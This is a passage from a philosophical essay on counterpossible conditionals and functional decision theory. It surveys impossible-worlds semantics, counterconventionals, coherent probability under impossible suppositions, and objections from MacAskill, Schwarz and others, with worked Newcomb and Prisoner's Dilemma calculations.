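This would help with suppositions such as "if intuitionistic logic were correct", where the antecedent names the logic that should apply. It helps less with $T$, because no logic takes us from $T$ to "the predictor foresaw two boxes" without also assuming that the predictor worked out $\delta$'s output correctly. In the actual world, she worked it out correctly and foresaw one box. If $T$ holds, only one of these can stay true without a further contradiction, and choosing a logic doesn't settle which. FDT keeps her accuracy and changes her prediction. A reasoner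 who does the opposite gets a world where the predictor made a mistake.

### Possible worlds first

Nolan tentatively proposes one general rule about closeness, the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, under which every possible world is closer to the actual one than any impossible world is. For example, when I say that I couldn't walk if I had no legs, I ignore worlds where I both have legs and don't, and worlds where walking is a mathematical operation that doesn't need legs.

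As we saw, the condition lets non-vacuists keep ordinary logic, including closure, when the antecedent is possible. French (2024), in *Reflection*, considers this the clearest argument for accepting it, and expresses the condition as a principle about possibility ($\Diamond$) and necessity ($\Box$):

$$\Diamond A \to (\Box C \to (A > C))$$

If $A$ is possible and $C$ is necessary, then $C$ would still be true if $A$ were.

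Nolan himself is hesitant about the condition. Suppose experts came to find intuitionistic logic a much more satisfactory basis for mathematics, and it led to breakthroughs in many fields and important new technology. If classical logic is in fact correct, the condition implies that intuitionistic logic would still be incorrect, because the closest possible worlds with all these breakthroughs are worlds where the experts are mistaken. But an open-minded classical logician might want to say that intuitionistic logic would turn out to be correct. Nolan concludes that people may sometimes prefer a slightly impossible world to a very bizarre possible one. French thinks non-vacuists can explain away such examples.

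FDT's proponents may need to break Nolan's condition as well, because it conflicts with Counterfactual Robustness, which Kocurek thinks their *de re* reading assumes. Let $D$ be the *de dicto* supposition "whatever algorithm I run outputs *two boxes*". Since $\delta$ outputs "one box" in all possible worlds, the agent runs something else, such as a CDT algorithm, in every possible world where $D$ holds. Under Nolan's condition, the closest of these worlds determine what would be true if $D$ were, so the agent should conclude that it would not be running $\delta$. Counterfactual Robustness instead requires the agent to be certain that it would still be running $\delta$ if $D$ were true.

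Nolan also describes a weaker condition, on which an impossible world can be just as close as a possible one but never closer. The conflict remains, because the closest worlds where $D$ holds would still include some where the agent runs another algorithm. The agent therefore could not conclude that it would be running $\delta$.

The condition doesn't restrict $T$ in this way, because no possible world makes $T$ true. An FDT agent could therefore respect the condition if it always supposed $T$ and never relied on $D$. It would then have to give up the half of Robustness that concerns $D$, and with it Kocurek's proof that the two suppositions always lead to the same choice. The agent could instead reject the condition when it reasons about itself, which Nolan would allow. But because $D$ is possible, the agent would then lose the guarantee that ordinary logic applies under $D$.

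### Whether arithmetic belongs with logic

Huang and Wen think philosophers have been wrong to treat all impossibilities alike. If an impossible world can break any law, then someone who supposes that water has a different chemical composition must needlessly give up classical logic as well. Their Stratified Counterpossible Logic (SCP) therefore separates normal worlds, which make up the set $N$ and obey classical logic, from anti-logical worlds, which need not obey it. Truth values in anti-logical worlds are as free as in Nolan's model.

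Within $N$, the model also records which worlds are metaphysically possible relative to each other. Write $R_M(w)$ for the worlds that are metaphysically possible from the standpoint of $w$. Huang and Wen's selection function takes the antecedent itself instead of the set of worlds where it is true, and has to obey three rules:

$$\sigma(A, w) \subseteq [A]$$

$$\text{if } A \text{ is metaphysically possible at } w, \quad \sigma(A, w) \subseteq R_M(w)$$

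$$\text{if } A \text{ is logically possible at } w, \quad \sigma(A, w) \subseteq N$$

So the function leaves the metaphysically possible worlds only when it has to, and leaves the normal worlds only when logic itself rules out the antecedent. Huang and Wen illustrate this with three suppositions. ("XYZ" is philosophers' usual name for an imaginary substance that looks and behaves like water.)

| Supposition | Where the selected worlds are | What still holds there |
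|---|---|---|
| I missed the bus | Among the metaphysically possible worlds | Classical logic and every metaphysical necessity, such as that water is H₂O |
| Water is XYZ | Among the normal worlds | Classical logic |
| Hobbes squared the circle | Among the anti-logical worlds | Only the supposition itself |

SCP allows the selection function to return no worlds, which makes the conditional automatically true, as vacuists say. Huang and Wen therefore also define a stronger system, SCP1, where the function must return at least one world.

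They don't discuss algorithms, so we have to decide which of these suppositions $T$ resembles. Their treatment of Hobbes suggests that arithmetic belongs with logic. If so, the selected worlds are anti-logical, and the agent can infer almost nothing about them. Suppose it accepts both "if $T$, the predictor would have foreseen two boxes" and "if $T$, the box would be empty if the predictor had foreseen two boxes". It still can't infer "if $T$, the box would be empty", because that step uses a rule of logic that may fail in these worlds. SCP1 doesn't help, because although it guarantees that some world is selected, the axioms it adds to SCP apply only to logically possible antecedents. The conditional about the empty box can still be true or false in a particular model, depending on the truth values its designer chose.

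There is also a good case for grouping arithmetical impossibilities with metaphysical ones. Pure logic doesn't rule out squaring a circle, and it doesn't determine what $\delta$ outputs. In the formal language of SCP, $T$ would be an atomic sentence, with no internal structure that could make it contradictory. It can therefore be true at a normal world, just as "water is XYZ" can. The agent can then use classical logic under the supposition that $T$, so the inference about the empty box is valid.

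However, the selected worlds now lie outside $R_M(w)$, where metaphysical necessities can fail, including, on this approach, the truths of arithmetic. Huang and Wen's motivating example has the same difficulty. They want "if gold had atomic number 50, gold would still be a metal" to be true, which is reasonable because tin has atomic number 50 and is a metal. But their rules also allow a selection function that picks normal worlds where gold has atomic number 50 and isn't a metal. To make the conditional true, someone has to decide that the closest worlds keep the fact that elements with this atomic number are metals.

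For $T$, somebody likewise has to decide which facts of arithmetic to keep, because they can't keep them all. If we extend the model so that normal worlds also obey the logic of "all" and "some", the axioms needed to calculate $\delta$'s output are enough to refute $T$. Every normal world where $T$ holds must then break some elementary law of arithmetic. Classing arithmetic with metaphysics lets the agent reason from its assumptions, but doesn't determine which assumptions it should make.

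### The same worlds in other words

Kocurek and Jerzak doubt that people who accept or reject counterlogicals are thinking about logically impossible worlds. The Liar sentence is "This sentence is not true." The conditional "If the Liar sentence were true and also not true, the moon would be cheese" sounds false. But it becomes hard to deny once we add that "and" and "not" have their classical meanings in the antecedent, since in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Apparently, people who called the original conditional false weren't giving these words their classical meanings.

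Quine had made a similar complaint about logicians who reject classical laws. He thought that someone who says a contradiction can be true has only changed the subject, by using "not" to mean something else. Kocurek and Jerzak agree that the meaning changes, but they think this change gives a counterlogical its content.

Kocurek and Jerzak compare counterlogicals with an argument about Pluto. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" to exclude bodies that haven't cleared the neighborhood of their orbit, so Pluto no longer counted. A supporter of the decision might say, "If Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too." This is false if it means that a change to Pluto's orbit would have changed theirs, but true if it means that a definition broad enough to include Pluto would include them. Following the philosopher Iris Einheuser, Kocurek and Jerzak call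 the sentence a counterconventional on the second reading, because we keep the facts and change the convention for using a word.

To model this, they evaluate each sentence at a pair $\langle w, c \rangle$, where $w$ is a possible world and $c$ is an interpretation. The interpretation determines in which worlds each simple sentence is true, and what "not", "and" and "or" mean. Suppose there are only two worlds, and $A$ is true in world 1 but not in world 2. Under the classical meaning of "not", "not $A$" is true only in world 2. Another interpretation could make "not $A$" true in both worlds. If "and" keeps its usual meaning, "$A$ and not $A$" is then true in world 1, even though world 1 is still an ordinary possible world.

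A counterfactual can change the world, the interpretation or both. "If $A$ were the case, $C$ would be" is true when $C$ is true at all the closest pairs of world and interpretation where $A$ is true. This also answers a puzzle from the philosopher Daniel Cohen about modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if $A$ then $C$" and $A$ to $C$. If modus ponens failed, and its failure implied the failure of another rule, modus tollens, would modus tollens fail too? Answering yes seems to require modus ponens itself. Kocurek and Jerzak answer yes if "implies" keeps its present meaning, and no if we interpret it as the antecedent suggests.

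Kocurek and Jerzak prove that their semantics and the unrestricted impossible-worlds semantics have the same logic for a language with the usual connectives, possibility, necessity and counterfactuals. Any pattern of true and false sentences at an impossible world also occurs at some possible world under some interpretation. So we can't decide between the two approaches by comparing the inferences they allow in that language.

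The two accounts differ in a richer language that can refer to interpretations. Such a language can express "if the Liar sentence were true and not true, *as we now use these words*, the moon would be cheese". On Kocurek and Jerzak's account this is always true, because no possible world makes a contradiction true in its classical sense. They are therefore vacuists about counterlogicals whose words keep their meanings, and non-vacuists about the rest. Someone who believes in impossible worlds can add one where the contradiction holds even in the classical sense. Kocurek has developed languages of this kind under the name hyperlogic, and *The Logic of Hyperlogic Part B* adds counterfactuals and reports of belief to them.

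The approaches also differ in how complex sentences get their truth values. Each sentence's value is stipulated separately at an impossible world, whereas at a pair the value of "$A$ and $C$" always depends on the values of $A$ and $C$, through whatever "and" means there.

### Relabeling an algorithm

Kocurek and Jerzak's main examples change the meaning of logical words, but $T$ doesn't contain any. To make $T$ true at a possible world, we have to reinterpret "$\delta$", "outputs" or "two boxes". Kocurek and Jerzak think that mathematical suppositions, such as a failure of Fermat's Last Theorem, may also involve a change of meaning, though they are less certain about this.

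Changing only what the words mean gives a useless result. If "two boxes" were a name for the act of taking one box, $T$ would be true and the agent would still get \$1,000,000.

We can also change the world and the words together. Kocurek and Jerzak's example is "if Pluto were a planet, astronomers would be overwhelmed" by the number of planets to keep track of. For this to be true, "planet" has to mean something broader, and the astronomers have to be overwhelmed, which they actually are not. For $T$, we can take a possible world where the programmers installed a CDT algorithm and the predictor studied it, and an interpretation where "$\delta$" names that algorithm. At this pair, $T$ is true and the opaque box is probably empty, but nothing impossible has happened.

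This is what FDT's proponents want in Newcomb's problem, but it looks very much like the *de dicto* supposition $D$ with an extra change of name. A harder test is the case of the two species at opposite ends of the universe who independently arrived at the same decision theory. Suppose a member of one species considers what would happen if $\delta$ returned something else. Keeping the *sentence* "the other species also runs $\delta$" true means that the other species must run the newly named algorithm too, so its behavior changes. Keeping the *facts* about the other species fixed makes the sentence false and leaves the behavior the same. Relabeling can reproduce the link that FDT needs only if the reasoner has already decided to hold the sentence fixed and let the facts change.

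Kocurek and Jerzak also mention a linguistic test that counts against treating $T$ this way. In an argument about definitions, "I consider Pluto to be a planet" sounds fine, because speakers can settle the matter by choosing how to use a word. "I consider Pluto to be more than $10^{22}$ kilograms" sounds wrong, because choosing how to use a word doesn't settle Pluto's mass. "I consider this program to output *two boxes*" sounds wrong in the same way. If $T$ is a claim about facts, and its words keep their meanings, then Kocurek and Jerzak's semantics makes every conditional that starts with $T$ true. The test is about ordinary English, though, so an agent's designer could still give the agent conditionals that change the meaning of "$\delta$".

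In his paper on FDT, Kocurek argues that this approach at least gives agents a method for judging counterpossibles. An agent looks for pairs of a world and an interpretation that make the antecedent true, and checks whether they also make the consequent true. Kocurek admits that this isn't a complete theory. There are a vast number of interpretations, but people consider only a few reasonable ones, and context determines which are reasonable.

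### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

FDT needs probabilities as well as conditionals that are true or false. To calculate the expected utility of two-boxing, the agent needs $P(s \,\|\, T)$, the probability of each state $s$ on the supposition that $T$. Schwarz doubts that these numbers would obey the laws of probability.

He reasons that an agent that supposes $T$ presumably stays certain of elementary mathematics, such as the axioms of Peano arithmetic. If it becomes unsure whether 0 = 1, "all bets are off". But some of these elementary facts entail that $T$ is false. A probability function that gives them probability 1 must therefore also give probability 1 to "not $T$", so it can't give probability 1 to $T$.

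Coherence matters to Schwarz because Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt James Joyce's representation theorem for CDT to FDT. A representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it maximizes expected utility. Joyce's version assumes that supposing something always turns one coherent set of probabilities into another.

Kocurek illustrates the worry with a simpler case, where the agent supposes "$A$ and not $A$". Write $P^*$ for its probabilities under this supposition.

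1. The agent is certain of what it supposes, so $P^*(A \wedge \neg A) = 1$.
2. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so $P^*(A) = 1$ and $P^*(\neg A) = 1$.
3. The probability of "not $A$" is always $1 - P^*(A)$, so $P^*(\neg A) = 0$.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. Kocurek replies that "not" has two senses in the argument. In the agent's own thinking, the supposition may have changed what "not" means, but the theorist uses "not" with its classical meaning to state the laws of probability. If $\neg$ and $\wedge$ stand for the agent's "not" and "and", and $-$ and $\cap$ for the theorist's, then the laws require that $P^*(-A) = 1 - P^*(A)$, but not that $P^*(\neg A) = 1 - P^*(A)$.

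The pairs of worlds and interpretations show why this works. Suppose the agent puts all its probability on pairs where $A$ and $\neg A$ are both true. The set of pairs where $A$ is true has probability 1, and so does the set where $\neg A$ is true. The set of pairs where $A$ is *not* true, which the theorist calls $-A$, has probability 0. So

$$P^*(A \wedge \neg A) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P^*(A \cap -A) = 0$$

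These are ordinary probabilities, spread over an unusual collection of pairs. The same reply works for Schwarz's original version. The agent can be certain of both $T$ and the sentences that express the axioms if it puts all its probability on pairs where they are all true. It must then stop assuming that whatever the axioms classically entail is also true in those pairs.

An agent that doesn't want to reinterpret anything can give up some arithmetic instead. Suppose the proof that $T$ is false uses $n$ axioms. If $T$ is certain and logic keeps its usual meaning, at least one of these axioms must be false, so the agent's doubts about them must add up to at least 1:

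$$P^*(\text{axiom } 1 \text{ is false}) + \dots + P^*(\text{axiom } n \text{ is false}) \geq 1$$

With ten axioms, the agent could still be 90 percent confident of each, provided it was certain that one of them was wrong. This is coherent, and less drastic than Schwarz's remark about 0 = 1 suggests. The agent can also still use ordinary arithmetic to add up its expected utilities, because it does that sum outside the supposition. But the laws of probability don't determine which axiom it should doubt.

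Kocurek's distinction also affects what the agent can put into its expected-utility formula. Suppose that under some supposition the agent gives probability 1 to "the opaque box is full" and also to "the opaque box is not full", in its own sense of "not". If it treats these as separate states, two-boxing scores

$$1 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 1 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}002{,}000$$

which is more money than the boxes could ever hold. To avoid this, the agent has to divide the possibilities as the theorist would, into states that never overlap. With impossible worlds, one such state might be a world where the box is both full and empty, and the agent then needs to know how much that is worth to it. Interpretations have an advantage here. Each pair contains a possible world, where the box holds a definite amount of money whatever the agent calls it.

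So an agent can have coherent probabilities under an impossible supposition, and Schwarz's objection doesn't show that FDT is incoherent. But coherence doesn't determine what the probabilities should be. Let $p$ be the probability that the opaque box is full, on the supposition that $\delta$ outputs "two boxes". The laws of probability allow any $p$ from 0 to 1, as long as the probability that the box is not full is $1 - p$. Two-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$ dollars, and one-boxing is worth \$990,000 as before.

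If the prediction changes along with $\delta$'s output, $p$ is 0.01, two-boxing is worth \$11,000, and the agent should take one box. An agent that already knows that $\delta$ outputs "one box" might instead hold the prediction fixed. Then $p$ is 0.99, two-boxing is worth \$991,000, and the agent should take both boxes, as it should whenever $p$ is above 0.989. To choose between these values of $p$, the agent has to know whether the prediction depends on what $\delta$ outputs.

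## Which other facts change when one algorithm's output is changed

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the prediction depends on what $\delta$ outputs, because the predictor works from a model of $\delta$. To illustrate this subjunctive dependence, they compare the agent and the predictor's model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, anyone who sees one display the sum of 6288 and 1048 can infer what the other displays for the same sum. The inference is weaker but still possible if the calculators might be faulty, and they treat an imperfect predictor the same way.

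That covers copies and good simulations. But an agent may also share its world with systems that compute nearly the same function, the same function on other inputs, or an unrelated function whose outputs tend to match the agent's. To apply FDT, we need to know which of these would change along with the agent's output.

### Logical graphs

Soares and Fallenstein represent this kind of dependence with a graph. For the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, a causal graph has a node for the agent's action, a node for the opponent's action, and an arrow from each to the agent's utility, but no arrow between the two actions. A logical graph adds a node, A(), for the output of the algorithm that both players run, and an arrow from A() to each action, so changing the value at A() changes both actions.

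They then consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The arrow from A() to the agent's action stays. The opponent's action now has two incoming arrows, one from A() and one from a node X, which stands for the random event that decides whether the opponent copies the agent or does the reverse. With the same payoffs as before (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 when only one defects), we get

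$$U(\text{cooperate}) = 0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0 = 1.6$$

$$U(\text{defect}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$$

The agent cooperates, but only narrowly. At 75 percent the two options would tie, and below that the agent would defect.

This result depends on why the players choose alike, as well as how often. Suppose instead that the two players had the same teacher, and that pupils of the same teacher choose alike 80 percent of the time. An observer might record the same frequencies, but the graph would have arrows from the teacher to both players and none from A() to the opponent, so an FDT agent would defect.

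One obstacle to using these graphs, according to Soares and Fallenstein, is that nobody knows how to construct them from a description of the world. CDT has part of this problem too, since someone has to decide which part of a collection of transistors counts as the agent's action, which gets difficult if the agent spreads itself over several machines. A logical graph also requires separating the algorithm from the hardware that runs it. A method for finding exact copies wouldn't be enough, because to draw the node X we have to split the opponent's program into a part that computes A() and a part that sometimes reverses the answer.

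The other obstacle is that nobody knows how a change at one node should spread to the rest. The answer is clear when the opponent's program calls A(), but much less clear when a program correlates with the agent's without referring to it, or when another agent acts on an imperfect model of it. jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, thinks that the problem is not well posed, that the counterfactuals FDT relies on do not exist, and that nobody can adequately formalize the theory.

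A commenter on the forum LessWrong replies to this kind of criticism that causal graphs have almost the same problem, because Pearl's definitions of causation are fairly circular and it is unclear what an intervention fundamentally is. The comparison is limited, because someone who doubts that a switch controls a lamp can flip the switch on some occasions and leave it alone on others, whereas no one can ever make $\delta$ return "two boxes" in Newcomb's problem.

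Yudkowsky and Soares have a test that avoids this difficulty because it concerns something an agent could really do. They consider which binding commitments a CDT agent would accept in advance. She would commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, since that makes the predictor likely to put in the million. She would refuse to commit to abstaining from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, since that wouldn't remove a lesion. An ordinary causal question is therefore enough to distinguish the predictor from the lesion. The test doesn't work for twins in separate rooms, though. If one twin commits herself to cooperating, this has no effect on the other, yet FDT requires their outputs to change together.

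### Changing a product and containing the damage

Philosophers have used similar graphs to study explanations that don't involve causes. Jonathan Schaffer (2016) and Alastair Wilson (2018) apply them to grounding, the relation between two facts when one holds in virtue of the other. Socrates and the set whose only member is him exist in exactly the same possible worlds, but the set seems to depend on the man. The graph therefore has an arrow from Socrates to the set but not back. This implies that if the set had not existed, Socrates would still have existed, which is a counterpossible. Philosophers choose the arrow's direction based on what they already believe about sets, much as someone drawing the graph for Newcomb's problem relies on what they already understand about the predictor.

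Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley (2017) use such models for mathematical facts. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years. One explanation is that 13 is prime, so predators with shorter cycles seldom appear in the same year as the cicadas. On that explanation, it seems the cicadas would have evolved a different cycle if 13 had not been prime.

For example, we can change 2 × 6 from 12 to 13. To keep the change small, we also change 6 × 2 to 13, but keep all of addition and every other product. Then 13 has 2 and 6 as factors, so it is no longer prime. The distributive law fails, because 2 × (5 + 1) is now 13 but (2 × 5) + (2 × 1) is still 12. The associative law also fails, because (2 × 2) × 3 is 12 but 2 × (2 × 3) is 13. If we give up these laws, no contradiction follows, but we have only described a different operation and called it multiplication.

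A predator that appears every six years appears for the second time after 6 + 6 years. Since we kept addition unchanged, that is year 12, and the predator misses the cicadas in year 13 as before. The altered product therefore makes no difference to the cicadas. To get the intended result, we have to use the altered product instead of the unaltered sum to calculate the length of two predator cycles. Two six-year cycles then last 13 years, and the predator meets every generation of cicadas. Both versions are coherent, and they differ only in which part of arithmetic determines what happens to the insects.

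An agent that supposes a different output for $\delta$ has the same choice. It can confine the change to that one node, in which case the predictor still predicted one-boxing, or it can let the change carry over to the prediction. Nothing in the altered function itself favors either option.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts no limit on which facts change. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, the closest world he imagines where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 has no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. If every output except the actual one led to such a world, an FDT agent would approve of whatever it was going to do, as long as the result was better than a world with nothing of value. The cicada example shows that a supposition about arithmetic doesn't have to be so drastic, but it doesn't establish that the milder supposition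 is correct.

Containing a change is also difficult within a single agent. In the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a commenter quotes a 2023 draft by Martín Soto about a predictor who wants to know what an agent would do if a certain digit of pi, which is odd, were even. The predictor can run a simulation in which she tells the agent that the digit is even, but the agent may calculate the digit and find that it is odd. The predictor would then have to falsify that calculation too, and Soto says there is no principled way to identify which part of the agent's computation to falsify.

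### Agents that are only similar

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) asks how changing one agent's output could change the output of the agent's brother, or of the next version of the same AI model. Both algorithms are mathematical functions, and he thinks there is no fact about what one function would return if another returned something it logically cannot return. He concludes that FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

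This objection goes too far, because the opponent who mirrors the agent 80 percent of the time has a program that refers to the agent's, so the graph is clear even though the program isn't an exact copy. The objection does apply when two programs resemble each other but neither refers to the other. The commenter who quotes Soto makes the related point that even a complete account of counterlogicals would give us only "Self-FDT", which reliably cooperates only with exact copies of itself, unless we also had an account of when two algorithms are similar enough.

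We can calculate what is at stake when an agent guesses wrongly about somebody similar. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let $r$ be the agent's probability that the other player's output would change along with its own. If it would not, let the other player cooperate with a fixed probability $p$. Then

$$U(\text{cooperate}) = 2r + 2p(1-r)$$

$$U(\text{defect}) = r + (2p+1)(1-r)$$

The difference is $2r - 1$, so the agent should cooperate if $r$ is more than one half, whatever $p$ is. An agent that overestimates the similarity may cooperate with a defector and get 0 instead of 1. An agent that underestimates it may defect against a copy, in which case both get 1 instead of 2.

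The probability $r$ is unusual because the players can't learn it just by watching each other. After years of watching, they could know how often they choose alike, but they would not have observed what one would do if the other's algorithm returned something it doesn't return. How often they agree is only a correlation, and in the example of the shared teacher an FDT agent ignores a correlation of 80 percent.

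Bentham's Bulldog argues that letting the agent use correlations would bring back the problem with EDT. An agent that asks what it would expect on learning that its algorithm returns "smoke" would expect to have the lesion, and so would abstain. We could try to avoid this by telling the agent to consider only what other algorithms would return, since a lesion isn't an algorithm. But Bentham's Bulldog then changes the story so that an algorithm checks people for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent's output now correlates with that algorithm's, so the agent abstains again.

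I don't see how anyone who wants to derive the arrows from correlations alone can answer this argument. An FDT agent with the right graph would smoke, because the checking algorithm checks for lesions and its output doesn't depend on the agent's decision. But whoever draws that graph must already know what the output depends on.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a paradox. Suppose someone who has been psychologically identical to the agent until now defects. The agent should then defect too. But if it defects, the two are running the same algorithm, so it should cooperate. If it cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so it should defect.

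The paradox arises only if the agent's choice determines whether the algorithms are the same. For programs, the code determines this before either one runs. Two programs can agree on every input so far and differ on the next one. If the two players run the same deterministic code on the same input, one can't defect while the other cooperates. If their code differs in a way that makes the other player defect whatever the agent does, the agent should defect, and doing so doesn't make the code identical. The agent may not know which situation it is in, but that uncertainty doesn't create a paradox.

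### The foreign calculator

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If people there read "–" as we do, the calculator computes the negative of each answer. If they use it to mark positive numbers and leave negative ones unmarked, the calculator computes the same answers as ours. MacAskill thinks the calculator is just a physical process and that the algorithm it runs depends on how people interpret its display.

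Another LessWrong commenter replies that an agent doesn't need to settle this. Suppose one twin sits in a red room and runs on code in the programming language C, while the other sits in a blue room and runs on code in an invented language that is just like C except that it swaps capital and small letters. The agent can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does. It can also take a record of the steps by which it reaches "cooperate", swap "red" and "blue" throughout, and show that the result is still a valid record. So if either twin cooperates, the other does too.

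This seems to handle the calculator example well, because the minus signs are only a difference in labels. But the proof assumes that the agent cooperates and derives what follows. If the agent can already refute that assumption, it can derive anything from it, just as proof-based UDT could derive anything from an action it provably didn't take. The proof therefore links the twins' actual outputs but doesn't provide a way to suppose different ones.

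MacAskill also worries that too many things would count as running the agent's algorithm. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the algorithm, then supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy too. David Chalmers's account of computation excludes most such coincidences. On his account, a physical system implements a program only if its parts would go through the corresponding states from every possible starting point, including those that never occur. The economy is very unlikely to do this for anything as complicated as a decision-maker. If it did, a proponent of FDT might reasonably say that the agent's decision matters to the economy.

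### A sudden change of advice

MacAskill's other objection is that tiny changes in the world can reverse FDT's advice. Suppose a physical condition S makes people likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem and also causes the opaque box to be full. S is like the lesion, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose someone checks for S and fills the box if they find it. MacAskill presumes that FDT would switch to one-boxing because the person filling the box is making a prediction.

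An FDT agent would take both boxes in either case, because somebody who looks only at S isn't modeling the algorithm, any more than a predictor who goes by eye color is. MacAskill's second version is harder to answer. In it, S changes by very small steps from something like a lesion into a detailed simulation of the agent. FDT recommends two-boxing at the start and one-boxing at the end, so at some point a minute physical change must reverse its advice.

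Every theory that recommends the best option has points where its recommendation changes. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 30 percent will leave it at home at 29.9 percent and take it at 30.1, which is harmless because the two options are nearly equally good there. But it would be strange if one-boxing were worse than two-boxing by \$1,000 at one step and better by \$999,000 at the next.

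To avoid such a jump, the link between the decision and the prediction has to come in degrees. Let $r$ now be the probability that the prediction would change along with the agent's output. With a perfectly accurate link, one-boxing is better by \$999,000, and without any link it is worse by \$1,000. One-boxing is therefore better on average by

$$999{,}000r - 1{,}000(1-r) = 1{,}000{,}000r - 1{,}000$$

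dollars. The options tie at $r = 0.001$, so if $r$ rises smoothly as S comes to resemble a simulation, the advice flips where the choice hardly matters. This works only if there is something for $r$ to be the probability of, which is what MacAskill disputes.

### The same algorithm on another problem

The change might also spread to the algorithm's own output on other inputs. As we saw, Schwarz asks whether FDT's output on a second problem stays fixed when an agent supposes a different output on the first. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) gives an example where this matters. Each of 1,000 identical, deterministic agents can pay \$1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, each agent who didn't gets \$1 million, and the volunteers get nothing. When all the agents have the same observations, either they all volunteer and lose \$1 each or none do and nobody gets anything,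 so none volunteer.

Then loops gives each agent a serial number. Suppose agent 1 considers returning "volunteer" for the input "1". If its algorithm's outputs for the other numbers stay fixed, volunteering costs the agent \$1 and gains it nothing. If the other outputs change too, everybody volunteers and loses \$1. So each agent declines to volunteer under either answer to Schwarz's question, and none of them gets the million.

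One version of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares reportedly prefer, does better here. In it, the agent supposes a whole policy, which assigns an action to every observation. Before an agent knows its number, a policy on which only number 1 volunteers has an expected value of 0.999 × 1,000,000 − 0.001 × 1, or about \$999,000. The policy specifies the algorithm's output for every serial number, so the agent doesn't have to work out how a change for one number affects the others. There are 1,000 policies with a single volunteer, all equally good, and Yudkowsky and Soares's paper has no rule for choosing among them. Supposing a policy also leaves open what *other* algorithms would do.

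### Procreation

Schwarz uses a case called Procreation to argue that the change can spread too far. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that children would make his life miserable, but he would much rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant probability that his father would have had none and the man would not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. A CDT agent would treat his existence as fixed, have no children, and live a much better life.

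Whether FDT recommends having children depends on the man's values and on how strongly his choice is linked to his father's. Suppose he values a miserable life at 10, a happy one at 100 and not existing at 0, and let $r$ be the probability that his father's choice would have changed with his own. Having children has an expected value of 10, and having none has an expected value of $100(1-r)$, so FDT recommends children only if $r$ is above 0.9. If he disliked nonexistence more, a weaker link would be enough.

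A reader of Schwarz's post objected that the story leads to a regress. The father must have had the same reason as the son, and so must the grandfather, but the first in the line had no such reason and would have had no children. Schwarz replied that he didn't mean the link to be certain, so nothing in the case is impossible. Even if the link were certain, one ancestor with a mistaken belief about his own father would be enough to start the line.

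FDT might avoid the verdict by holding fixed whatever the agent has already observed, including that he exists. But this would also change its advice in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. An agent who sees the million and holds that fact fixed will take both boxes, and FDT's proponents want him to take only one. They could accept FDT's verdicts in both cases, or they could find a reason to hold the agent's existence fixed but not the contents of a box he can see.

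### Pragmatic FDT

A 2026 proposal called pragmatic FDT, or p-FDT, sets aside the question of whether two algorithms are the same. An agent instead looks for a mapping between its own decision process and some other process, one that it can construct, test and use to its advantage. If $f$ is the agent's function and $g$ is the other one, a mapping $\varphi$ pairs their inputs and their outputs so that

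$$g(\varphi(x)) = \varphi(f(x))$$

For MacAskill's calculators, $\varphi$ leaves the inputs unchanged and adds or removes a minus sign in the output. A mapping can also be partial. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond to a low offer in the same way but match in nothing else.

The agent then decides in four steps:

1. It works out which action CDT recommends and what its expected utility is. This is the default.
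2. It searches for mappings that are probably correct, using ordinary evidence.
3. For each mapping, it finds the choice that would do best if the matched process changed along with its own. It gives this outcome the probability $r$ that the mapping is correct. With probability $1-r$, it assumes that the world behaves as CDT says.
4. If the best choice for some mapping scores higher than the default, the mapping is "exploitable". The agent follows the exploitable mapping with the highest score, or CDT if there is none.

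For step 2, the agent might gather evidence by inspecting two programs' code, or by running both on many inputs to look for one where they disagree. It might also put a supposed predictor through randomized trials to check that she isn't just relying on a gene.

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent. Let $p$ be the probability that CDT assigns to the box being full. The default is to take both boxes, which scores $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$. The obvious mapping pairs the agent's choice with the simulation's, and on this mapping one-boxing scores $1{,}000{,}000r + 1{,}000{,}000p(1-r)$. If $r$ is 0.99 and $p$ is 0.5, one-boxing scores \$995,000 and two-boxing scores \$501,000, so the agent takes one box. If the predictor instead relies on a gene, no mapping passes the tests, because the gene doesn't vary with the decision, and the agent takes both boxes.

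Taken literally, step 4 fails when the agent can predict its own choice too well. An agent that expects to take one box also expects the box to be full. If its $p$ is 0.9995, the default scores \$1,000,500. One-boxing can never score more than \$1,000,000, so the mapping isn't exploitable and the agent takes both boxes, which a good predictor would have foreseen. We can fix this by also scoring two-boxing under the mapping, which gives the earlier difference of $1{,}000{,}000r - 1{,}000$. But the agent must then suppose that the simulation took both boxes, although it is nearly certain that the simulation took one.

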